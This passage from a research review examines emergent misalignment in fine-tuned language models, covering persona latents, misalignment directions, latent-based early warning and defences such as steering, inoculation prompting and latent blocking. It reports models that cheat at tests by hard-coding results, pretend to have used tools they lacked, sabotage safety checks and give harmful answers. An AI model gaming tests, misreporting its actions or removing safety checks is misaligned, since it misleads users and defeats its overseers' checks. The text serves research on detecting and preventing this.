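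In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose strength fell most after training on bad advice. Many of those that mattered for misalignment respond to answers in question-and-answer text, explanations or practical advice. OpenAI calls the latent that fell most, #-1, the "assistant persona" latent. In web documents, it responds to instructional text with a tone like ChatGPT's, and in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

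Steering each misaligned model back towards this latent reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1%. But steering the original GPT-4o away from many of the latents that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment. Steering with the toxic and sarcastic latents, by contrast, could both cause and reduce misalignment.

OpenAI concludes that the bad personas drive misalignment, while the assistant persona protects against it. This adds a step to the original explanation, because a model taking on a new character may also have to stop playing its usual one. Steering the original model away from the assistant persona did not make it malicious, which suggests that weakening that persona is not enough on its own. OpenAI speculates that any change of persona works this way, including a harmless one, but has tested the idea only for emergent misalignment.

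### Finding the responsible latents in a single model

The latents that change most between two models may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and comparing models also requires a well-behaved version of the same model. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) replaced the comparison with a method that needs only the misaligned model.

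They collected prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and asked which latents made the bad answer more probable. The direct test would be to reset an activation's component along a latent's direction to its average value, then measure how much the loss on the bad answer rises. Doing this for two million latents would be too expensive, so they estimated the effect from the slope of the loss:

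estimated rise in loss = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at one token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. Suppose the activation extends 2 units further along d than average, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit. The estimate is then −(−0.2) × 2 = 0.4, so resetting the component to average should raise the loss by about 0.4. A latent scores highly only if it affects the answer and is more active than usual. The estimate is poor where the gradient changes quickly.

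Dupre la Tour and Mossing took 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a model trained on false health information. For each pair, they averaged this score over the tokens of each prompt and subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's. The 100 top-scoring latents included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than did the 100 latents whose strength differed most between two models.

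They repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, and the same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. They call it the "provocative" latent, and it activates on angry political arguments. This complicates the persona explanation a little, because the latent seems to track an extreme tone that many characters could share.

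### A direction shared between models

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reached a similar result in June 2025 without an autoencoder. They took the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

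Soligo and colleagues called this direction convergent because models trained on different bad datasets yielded similar ones. The cosine similarity between them was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, later found that this similarity does not extend to models trained on code. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, which fits OpenAI's finding that different latents produce different misbehaviour.

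A direction obtained this way shows that many misaligned models have something in common, but it comes without a description, so on its own it gives no reason to call that thing a persona. The autoencoder gave the team texts to read, and these suggested a character.

Researchers have also begun to look for the parts of the model that produce the direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the parallel units in an attention component, in three separately trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three of the five heads ranked highest for contributing to misalignment were the same in every version. Activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

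### Where the characters come from

The explanation depends on the characters being present before fine-tuning, which the original work mostly inferred. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Before any bad fine-tuning, Nadaf used these differences to find a small set of directions that was largely shared across four subjects.

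When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the misalignment rate was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when he removed random directions. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the model may have lost the ability to play any bad character. Removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute by then. Nadaf also started from a finished chat model, so he can't tell whether the directions came from pre-training or from the later training that made it an assistant.

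*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) complicates the persona explanation. When Qwen2.5 models learned insecure code through LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, their activations moved towards a misaligned persona. When all the weights were trained, the activations moved slightly away from it, whether the code was secure or not. The training method can't be the whole reason for this difference, because Wang and colleagues trained all of GPT-4o's weights and still saw the toxic persona become more active.

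In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. Most of the latents that changed had no apparent connection with misalignment. But in all four models, latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation became stronger, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity became weaker.

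Vetter and colleagues chose 126 latents whose descriptions seemed relevant and steered with each. About a fifth caused misalignment. Steering with the strongest, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the three smaller models, they also tried latents picked at random from those that had increased most, and these had almost no effect. The descriptions therefore helped identify candidates. How much a latent had increased did not predict its effect, which supports OpenAI's reason for developing attribution.

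To find out where the latents might have come from, the team ran a million web documents through the models and looked at the texts that most activated each of 23 latents that had caused misalignment. Stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking or cynical writing came up repeatedly. This suggests, but does not prove, that such texts created the latents. The models' training data are secret, so the team used a public collection instead.

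They then fine-tuned three of the models on the documents they had found, after tidying the text and adding a suitable question to each. This did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, fine-tuning on these pairs made Gemma 3 misaligned 10.4% of the time, with less than 10% incoherence. With the same training settings, pairs inspired by random documents made it misaligned 4.0% of the time.

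The subject matter therefore had an effect only after a model had rewritten it as an assistant's answers. One interpretation Vetter and colleagues offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the assistant's role, rather than teaching it a new one. On this view, a villain's speech in a web page does not link the villain to the assistant. The experiment cannot show whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style was responsible. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code and maths answers written by people. The toxic persona latent's activation hardly rose, and misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent.

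### Does the explanation need a character at all?

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* accepts that the assistant shifts towards a darker character but proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. It tests this by having models answer a moral questionnaire in many roles, without examining their internals.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers an explanation that does not require a persona. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap, and training that strengthens one concept also strengthens those with nearby directions. In Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss models, the latents for data that causes misalignment were closer to harmful latents than the latents for harmless data were.

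Both accounts could be true. The directions for bad advice and toxic speech may lie close together because the same characters produced both in the training texts. If overlap alone is responsible, however, fine-tuning should strengthen any neighbouring latent, whatever it represents. If the model has adopted a character, its new faults should be ones that tend to occur together in the same kind of person.

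## Did the persona explanation predict misalignment that testing had missed?

If fine-tuning makes a model misbehave by strengthening a character, that character might be detectable before the misbehaviour is common enough for a tester to notice. Wang and colleagues argue that latent #10, the "toxic persona", can give this early warning, and suggest that developers use such latents for this purpose. They found that the latent separated misaligned models from aligned ones. More interestingly, it also rose in models that scored 0% on their black-box misalignment test, so the two measures gave different results.

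### Separating models that testing had already sorted

The reading for each model is the latent's average activation over the 44 test prompts, minus its average in the original GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues compared models they had trained on good or bad answers in various subjects, and this difference separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. For the most relevant latents, activations on a single prompt could accurately distinguish the two groups. Prompts chosen to bring out misalignment worked better than everyday instructions.

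This was an easy test because the team had picked latent #10 out of 2.1 million on the grounds that its activation rose in misaligned models and it could steer misalignment on the same 44 prompts. They also knew from reading the models' answers which ones were misaligned, so the latent only reproduced a distinction they had already made through black-box testing.

To check whether someone could have found the toxic persona latent without knowing about emergent misalignment, the team ranked the latents again, using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the descriptions of the top 100 might well have become suspicious. But two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000, and the team still needed the misalignment prompts to find out which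 latents affected behaviour.

### A rise at 5% bad data

The latent and the test first gave different results in an experiment on mixed data. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. Some misalignment appeared on the 44 prompts once 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% were insecure code. In both cases, latent #10 had already risen substantially with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

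The latent therefore correctly predicted that more of the same data would cause misalignment. But the model trained on 5% bad data may not have been misaligned itself. It may have given malicious answers too rarely for the test to catch, or only to kinds of prompt the test didn't include. Or the character may have become slightly stronger without changing any answers, in which case the test missed no misbehaviour.

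Black-box methods could have given some warning too. Wang and colleagues ran their wider set of tests on the models trained on mixtures of secure and insecure code. As the share of insecure code grew, the score on the test for security holes was the first to rise above that of a model trained only on secure code. A developer who checked the model's code would have seen a problem before the broad misalignment appeared, though Wang and colleagues do not report whether it would have been visible as early as the latent's rise.

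A developer could also read the training data. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one. The developer would still have to recognise it, which is easy if it tells people never to see a doctor but harder if it contains a subtly wrong dose or a security hole.

### How many answers would a tester need?

A score of 0% means only that the tester saw no misaligned answers. If each answer is misaligned with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n answers is

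(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a malicious answer once in 1,000 times, a sample of ten answers to each of the 44 prompts (440 in total) has a 64% chance (0.999⁴⁴⁰) of containing no malicious answers. With 3,000 answers, that chance falls to 5%.

| Answers sampled | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate | Failure rate that would go unseen 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 64% | 0.68% |
| 1,100 | 33% | 0.27% |
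| 3,000 | 5% | 0.10% |

Wang and colleagues don't state how many answers they sampled, but their figures fit about 25 per prompt, or 1,100 in all. One remaining misaligned answer made up 0.1% of a model's score, and the rates on single questions were 8% and 28%. If a model's true failure rate were 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain no misaligned answers a third of the time.

The paper doesn't report sampling more answers from the models in which the latent rose first. This was the obvious check, and a few thousand more answers would have taken little compute compared with training a sparse autoencoder on 136 billion tokens. We therefore know only that the latent did better than one black-box test of modest size, not whether it would have done better than a thorough one.

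The calculation also assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce a bad answer, which is far from true. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) put 350 questions to versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on six kinds of bad data. Every version gave harmful answers to more of the questions when the researchers counted the worst of ten answers instead of a single answer.

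Small changes in wording also matter. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the ends of the eight questions from Betley's team, scored 30 answers to each variant for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores. The averages for variants of the same question spanned a range of 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. A tester looking for a rare fault should therefore vary the prompts as well as repeat them.

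### A model that cheats at its tests

The other disagreement involved reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, for example by skipping the automatic tests or hard-coding the expected results. They also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning.

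Both models scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. Latent #10 was still more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a version trained on honest solutions, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

This time the models did have hidden misbehaviour. The team tested whether they would pretend to have used tools they did not have, remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, or invent facts about events after their training data ended. The cheating GPT-4o did worse than its honest counterpart on all three tests, and the cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two.

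This is the best evidence for an early warning, because the latent rose in a model that had faults the main test had missed. But the team say they built the extra tests because they suspected that reward hacking might lead to subtler faults. They don't say that they got the idea from the latent, and black-box tests could have found all three faults without the latent.

The latent was also an imprecise guide to the faults. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model sabotage safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not increase pretended tool use. A different latent, which responds to characters lying to each other, was the second most effective at increasing pretended tool use.

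In another case, the main test found a problem that checking latent #10 would probably have missed. The version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made such answers more frequent, in some cases tripling the misalignment rate. But latent #10 was not very active in models trained on human-written data.

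A better monitor would track more than one latent. OpenAI later found that latents for a helpful assistant weaken during bad fine-tuning, which could provide a second signal, but that finding also came from models already known to be misaligned.

### Forecasting from the training data

It would be more useful still to know what a dataset will do before training on it. One proposal comes from Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, which researchers obtain by giving a model opposite instructions. As Li and colleagues describe it, for evil one records the model's activations when its instructions tell it to be evil and when they tell it to be kind, and takes the difference:

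v = (average activation with the evil instruction) − (average activation with the kind instruction)

Chen and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning moves a model along persona vectors, which could account for emergent misalignment. To forecast a dataset's effect, they measure how far the dataset's answers extend along a trait's vector, compared with the model's own answers to the same questions. If the dataset's answers extend further, fine-tuning will probably strengthen the trait. The behavioural baseline for this forecast is to have a person or another model read the same dataset and judge how malicious it is.

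Wang and colleagues tried a different forecast that also needs no fine-tuning. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting bad advice, so they used the size of the improvement to guess whether a dataset contained bad advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000. Random guessing would score the proportion of bad datasets, which was two-thirds if the comparison included both kinds of wrong answer, so 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. They do not compare the method with a model that reads the advice and judges whether it is wrong.

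A harder test is to compare a dataset of insecure code requested for an educational purpose with one that lacks that purpose, because only the user's stated reason for wanting the code differs. Nadaf computed the first training step that each dataset would cause in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He then calculated how much that step would shift the model's preference from well-behaved towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of unrelated prompts.

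The insecure dataset produced the larger shift in 69% of the groups, but the average difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. The size of the first shift predicted how far the preference moved over 375 training steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, mostly because it identified prompts on which any training would easily move the preference. A step on harmless chat data pushed towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did, as measured by alignment with the same shift.

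The forecast also did not hold for the models' written answers. A judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version, which reverses the order Betley's team had found. The method relies on gradients and uses no persona direction, so even a perfect forecast would not have confirmed the persona explanation.

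### A rival predictor: distance from the training data

In August 2026, Li and colleagues argued that a persona is not needed to explain emergent misalignment, because a simpler measure predicts it. They use the original model, before any bad training, to predict which prompts the fine-tuned model will answer badly.

They took 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and kept the 822 that another model, told to be evil, had answered harmfully. For each prompt, they recorded the original model's activation h at the last token in one layer. They did the same for the prompts in the fine-tuning dataset and averaged those activations to get a centre, c. The distance between a prompt and the training data is then

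distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

where cos is the cosine similarity, so the distance is 0 when the two point the same way.

Next, they fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. They tested 12 combinations of six models and four datasets (insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice). In all 12, the prompts closest to the training data produced the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm fell with every increase in distance. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

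The figure makes single prompts look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20. They also reported the layer that worked best for each model, although the correlation held across many layers. The result can also depend on how distance is measured. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, straight-line distance reversed the correlation's sign, because the activations at that layer differed much more in length than in angle.

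This predictor competes with the persona explanation, but it is also an internal method because it uses the original model's activations. A black-box version would compare the prompts' wording or subject with the training data. Li and colleagues did not test one, so it is unknown how much, if at all, using activations improves the predictions.

They did check how much freedom a prompt leaves for the answer, which anyone can judge from the text. "Write me a poem" leaves a lot, while a request to translate a sentence leaves little. For the three advice datasets, the more open-ended prompts were much closer to the training data. A tester could therefore have guessed from the wording alone which prompts were most at risk, and the internal distance measure may add little to that guess. For insecure code there was no such link, so the case that the measure adds something is stronger there.

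### Directions that do not transfer

Li and colleagues also tested how much the format of the training data matters. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as programming functions that returned the advice, and turned insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for help. Changing the format while keeping the content lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. If fine-tuning worked only by showing the model what kind of character it was playing, the same bad advice should have had a more similar effect in both formats.

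They then returned to the "convergent" misalignment direction, which had seemed nearly the same across models trained on different bad advice. They extracted it again from models trained on data in different formats. One dataset contained no harmful advice, only unpopular tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Base model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
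|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

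Directions from models trained on conversations were similar even when the subjects had little in common. Directions from advice-trained models were much less similar to those from code-trained models. Most of these pairs were nearly perpendicular, although the direction for medical advice written as code somewhat resembled the one for ordinary medical advice.

In one ablation, removing a misalignment direction taken from another model made a model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The test covered only one pair of models and didn't compare the result with removing a random direction. It is also unclear why removing an almost unrelated direction made the model worse.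 Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a direction from one misaligned model will detect or fix misalignment in another.

Nadaf's results partly fit this pattern. In three Qwen models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, fine-tuning moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. Li's group would expect this similarity because all three models were trained on advice.

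But Nadaf also has evidence that code and advice are linked before any bad fine-tuning. He extracted his persona directions from four subjects, one of which was programming. The directions common to all four captured 89% of the set for programming and 94% of the set for sports. Before that fine-tuning, therefore, the model represents a reckless programmer much like a reckless adviser, even if fine-tuning on code and on advice moves it in different directions.

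Nadaf saved these directions before training any misaligned model, so he could not have adjusted them to fit the results. Adding them to the original model made it misaligned, and distance from the training data cannot explain this because no training data was involved. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* also reports a persona direction that causes misalignment in Qwen2.5 and that researchers can transplant into another model.

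### Is the fine-tuned model like a model told to be evil?

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. If it were, we might expect a fine-tuned model to resemble one instructed to be evil. They compared the two on all 2,000 chatbot prompts, using four models trained on insecure code. In the fine-tuned models, harm fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average correlation was −0.08 in the models told to be evil, and +0.43 when the original models were instead shown eight examples of evil answers.

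The averages combine models with very different results. In Olmo, the correlation was almost the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The models told to be evil were also more harmful overall, scoring 50 on average, compared with 28 after fine-tuning. An instruction in every prompt may produce a strong character on all kinds of prompt, while fine-tuning on code may produce a weaker one that appears more readily on familiar kinds. The comparison is therefore evidence against fine-tuning completely changing a model's character, but is consistent with a partial change.

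Distance also fails as a predictor when a prompt's meaning stays the same. For the variants with random tokens, its correlation with harm was between −0.06 and −0.12. The misalignment direction did better in some models, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69. Li and colleagues then fitted a new direction to the fine-tuned models' harm scores on the 822 prompts. It predicted the effects of random tokens (correlations of 0.53 to 0.75) better than those of paraphrases (0.33 to 0.42). This direction works on prompts it was not fitted to, but it can't be used to predict misalignment before training, because fitting it requires answers from a model that is already misaligned.

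### How coherent is the new character?

A malicious but honest person would admit to being malicious, and the insecure-code version of GPT-4o rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100. To test whether this holds in general, Weckauff and colleagues showed each of their six Qwen models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system 96 to 100% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet these last three gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The paper calls the first group "coherent" personas and the second "inverted".

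The models differed in the same way when they had to identify which of two answers was their own. The insecure-code model recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones. The model trained on bad financial advice recognised 99% of its harmful answers.

The persona explanation did not predict this split. In its simplest form, the same character should produce both the harmful answers and the model's description of itself. A preliminary look at the activations suggests that the two are separate, because the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were almost at right angles in every model. The split also doesn't follow the difference between code and advice, since the model trained on legal advice behaved like the one trained on insecure code. For testers, asking a model whether it is misaligned is therefore a poor substitute for reading its answers.

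*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning also blurs a model's characters. It had four models answer the moral questionnaire in 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. All four models also became less consistent when they answered repeatedly in the same role, though secure code had much of the same effect. None showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so they had not simply become less capable.

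The original persona explanation did not make this prediction about behaviour, which testers can check without seeing the model's internals. The original models' ratings for care and fairness fell when the researchers told them to play a toxic character. Those ratings stayed high in the models trained on insecure code, which a simple switch to such a character would not explain.

Activations in one of the four models, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, give the idea some support. After training on insecure code, the differences between 1,000 roles occupied about 10% fewer effective dimensions in the last layer, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. The effect was small in most other layers. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that the overall arrangement of personality traits in activation space changes very little after bad fine-tuning.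 Both findings could be right if the damage is mostly confined to the layers that turn a role into words.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

Another explanation is that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment in one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compares a model's internal representations of the two. The general representation fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances. This could explain why the bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data, whether or not the general representation represents a character.

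| Account | Prompts that should go wrong | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The model adopts a character | Any on which the character would behave badly, even if they are unlike the training data | Faults that occur together in the same kind of person, including what it says about itself |
| Harm spreads to nearby prompts | Those closest to the training data in the original model | A new format changes the spread, even with the same content |
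| The ability to play characters deteriorates | Many, including harmless role-play | Cruder and less consistent answers in every role |
| General misalignment is easier to learn | Prompts in many subjects | Keeping the fault to one subject makes the training data harder to fit |

Nadaf tested another prediction of the persona account. If the model treats bad answers as evidence about who is writing, the same amount of bad data should be stronger evidence of general recklessness when it covers several subjects. A person who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more likely to be reckless in general than someone who is wrong only about medicine.

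Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects. The difference is in the predicted direction but could be due to chance, and a mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%. A more sensitive measure, the probability the model gave to misaligned answers, supported the prediction. When Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of well-behaved answers, one of his two comparisons reversed.

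A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on insecure code while removing the persona directions that Nadaf fixed in advance, then check its responses to prompts far from the training data as well as close to it. If the misbehaviour depends on the persona, both sets of responses should become safer. If harm spreads by similarity alone, removing the persona should make little difference to either.

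## Did the persona explanation lead to better ways of preventing or reversing misalignment?

The simplest way to reverse emergent misalignment is to fine-tune the model a little more, on good answers. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, on about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training the misaligned model on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to programming, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

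On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, although some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one retrained on good health advice. Good data from another subject therefore seems to reduce general misalignment more than it reduces insecure coding.

A developer with a few hundred good examples can re-align a model through an ordinary fine-tuning service, without an autoencoder or access to activations. This sets a high standard for any fix based on the model's internals.

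### Steering a finished model

Steering against the toxic persona latent also reduces misalignment, but less completely. Wang's team achieved a reduction of around 85% by steering latents while staying within its 10% limit on incoherent answers, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025).

Steering towards the assistant persona latent worked much better, leaving misalignment below 1%, and no other latent restored good behaviour without making the answers less coherent. But steering a model this way all the time might make it worse at writing fiction, which a coherence test would not detect. When OpenAI had GPT-5 compare answers steered in each direction, GPT-5 described those steered towards the latent as clear, neutral and practical, and those steered away from it as creative and whimsical.

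Researchers also can't easily tell in advance which latent to use. In the open models that Vetter and colleagues studied, steering against one Gemma 2 latent, associated with megalomaniac declarations, cut misalignment from 17–28% to about 1%. But steering against the latents that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it.

Steering has to continue for as long as people use the model, so a permanent change to the weights would be more convenient. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the persona directions out of a finished model's weights, but none removed the tendency to misbehave. After the most thorough edit, adding the persona directions to the activations brought misalignment back at the same strength as in the unedited model. These tests measured the probabilities the model gave to good and bad answers. All three edits used the same method to translate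 directions in the activations into changes to the weights, so another method might work better.

### Explaining the bad behaviour away

In the original experiments by Betley's team, models showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions when the training prompts gave a good reason for the insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general method. It adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out after training.

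When the instruction already calls for malice, a malicious answer is more probable from the start, so training doesn't have to change the model's general character as much to produce it. Tan and colleagues first showed the effect with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts told the model always to speak Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. If they told it always to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish without them.

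They then used the "malicious, evil" instruction on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating at tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data and did not do significantly worse on general instruction-following tests.

Whether the instruction works depends on its content. An instruction that described a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similar one that did not mention the errors failed. Even single words matter, since prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.

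Wichers and colleagues tested the same idea at about the same time in small open models, with similar success. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in the company's production reinforcement learning.

### Adding the unwanted direction during training

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which applies much the same reasoning to activations. Researchers add the persona vector for evil to the model's activations at one layer throughout fine-tuning, and stop when training ends. A simplified example shows why adding a trait can prevent it. Suppose the original model's activation extends 0 units in the evil direction, but the bad training answers are easiest to predict when it extends 3.

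| Units the researchers add | Units the weights learn to supply | Units left when steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose fitting the training data requires a model to become 3 units more evil. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change to supply those 3 units, and the finished model keeps them. If researchers supply the 3 units during training, the weights don't need to change to provide them. If researchers supply 5, training changes the weights to offset the extra 2, so the finished model, which runs without the researchers' units, is less evil than the original.

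The last row of the table suggests that subtracting the evil direction during training should increase misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Nadaf reports this effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random direction of the same size lowered it. The experiment used only one training run per condition.

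Nadaf's ablation during training works differently. It fixes the component at zero, so changes to the weights cannot compensate along that direction. The ablation prevented misalignment but also hurt performance on the narrow task.

### Blocking the latents that cause misalignment

A more selective method constrains only a few latents known to cause misalignment and lets fine-tuning change the rest of the activations freely. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 such latents in Llama 3.1 8B with a procedure similar to OpenAI's. They compared the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, then kept latents that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the trained one.

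During fine-tuning, they run a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. For a latent that becomes stronger in misaligned models, they add a penalty:

penalty = max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the latent's strength in the model being trained and z₀ is its strength in the frozen copy. If z₀ is 2 and z rises to 5, the penalty is (5 − 2)² = 9, but if z falls to 1, there is no penalty. For latents that weaken in misaligned models, the penalty applies when z falls below z₀ instead. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the total penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

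Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers 40% of the time. A moderate λ reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A very high λ reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty reduced misalignment to about 3% and kept incoherence close to normal.

Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment in other subjects, including health advice, legal advice and insecure code. On average across six of these subjects, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models gave the intended bad advice 4.14% less often. Penalising random latents, or those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all, so the steering tests were needed to identify the causal latents.

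When training continued beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a high penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the blocked layer with those of the original model while the retrained model wrote its answers, and the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, probably in latents they had not blocked. They searched again and found new latents that could steer misalignment, and blocking these as well kept it lower. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalised movement along a trait's direction, because training shifted the model along other directions that had the same effect.

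### Comparing the defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on the same models and data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then tested it on questions about the training subject and on unrelated questions.

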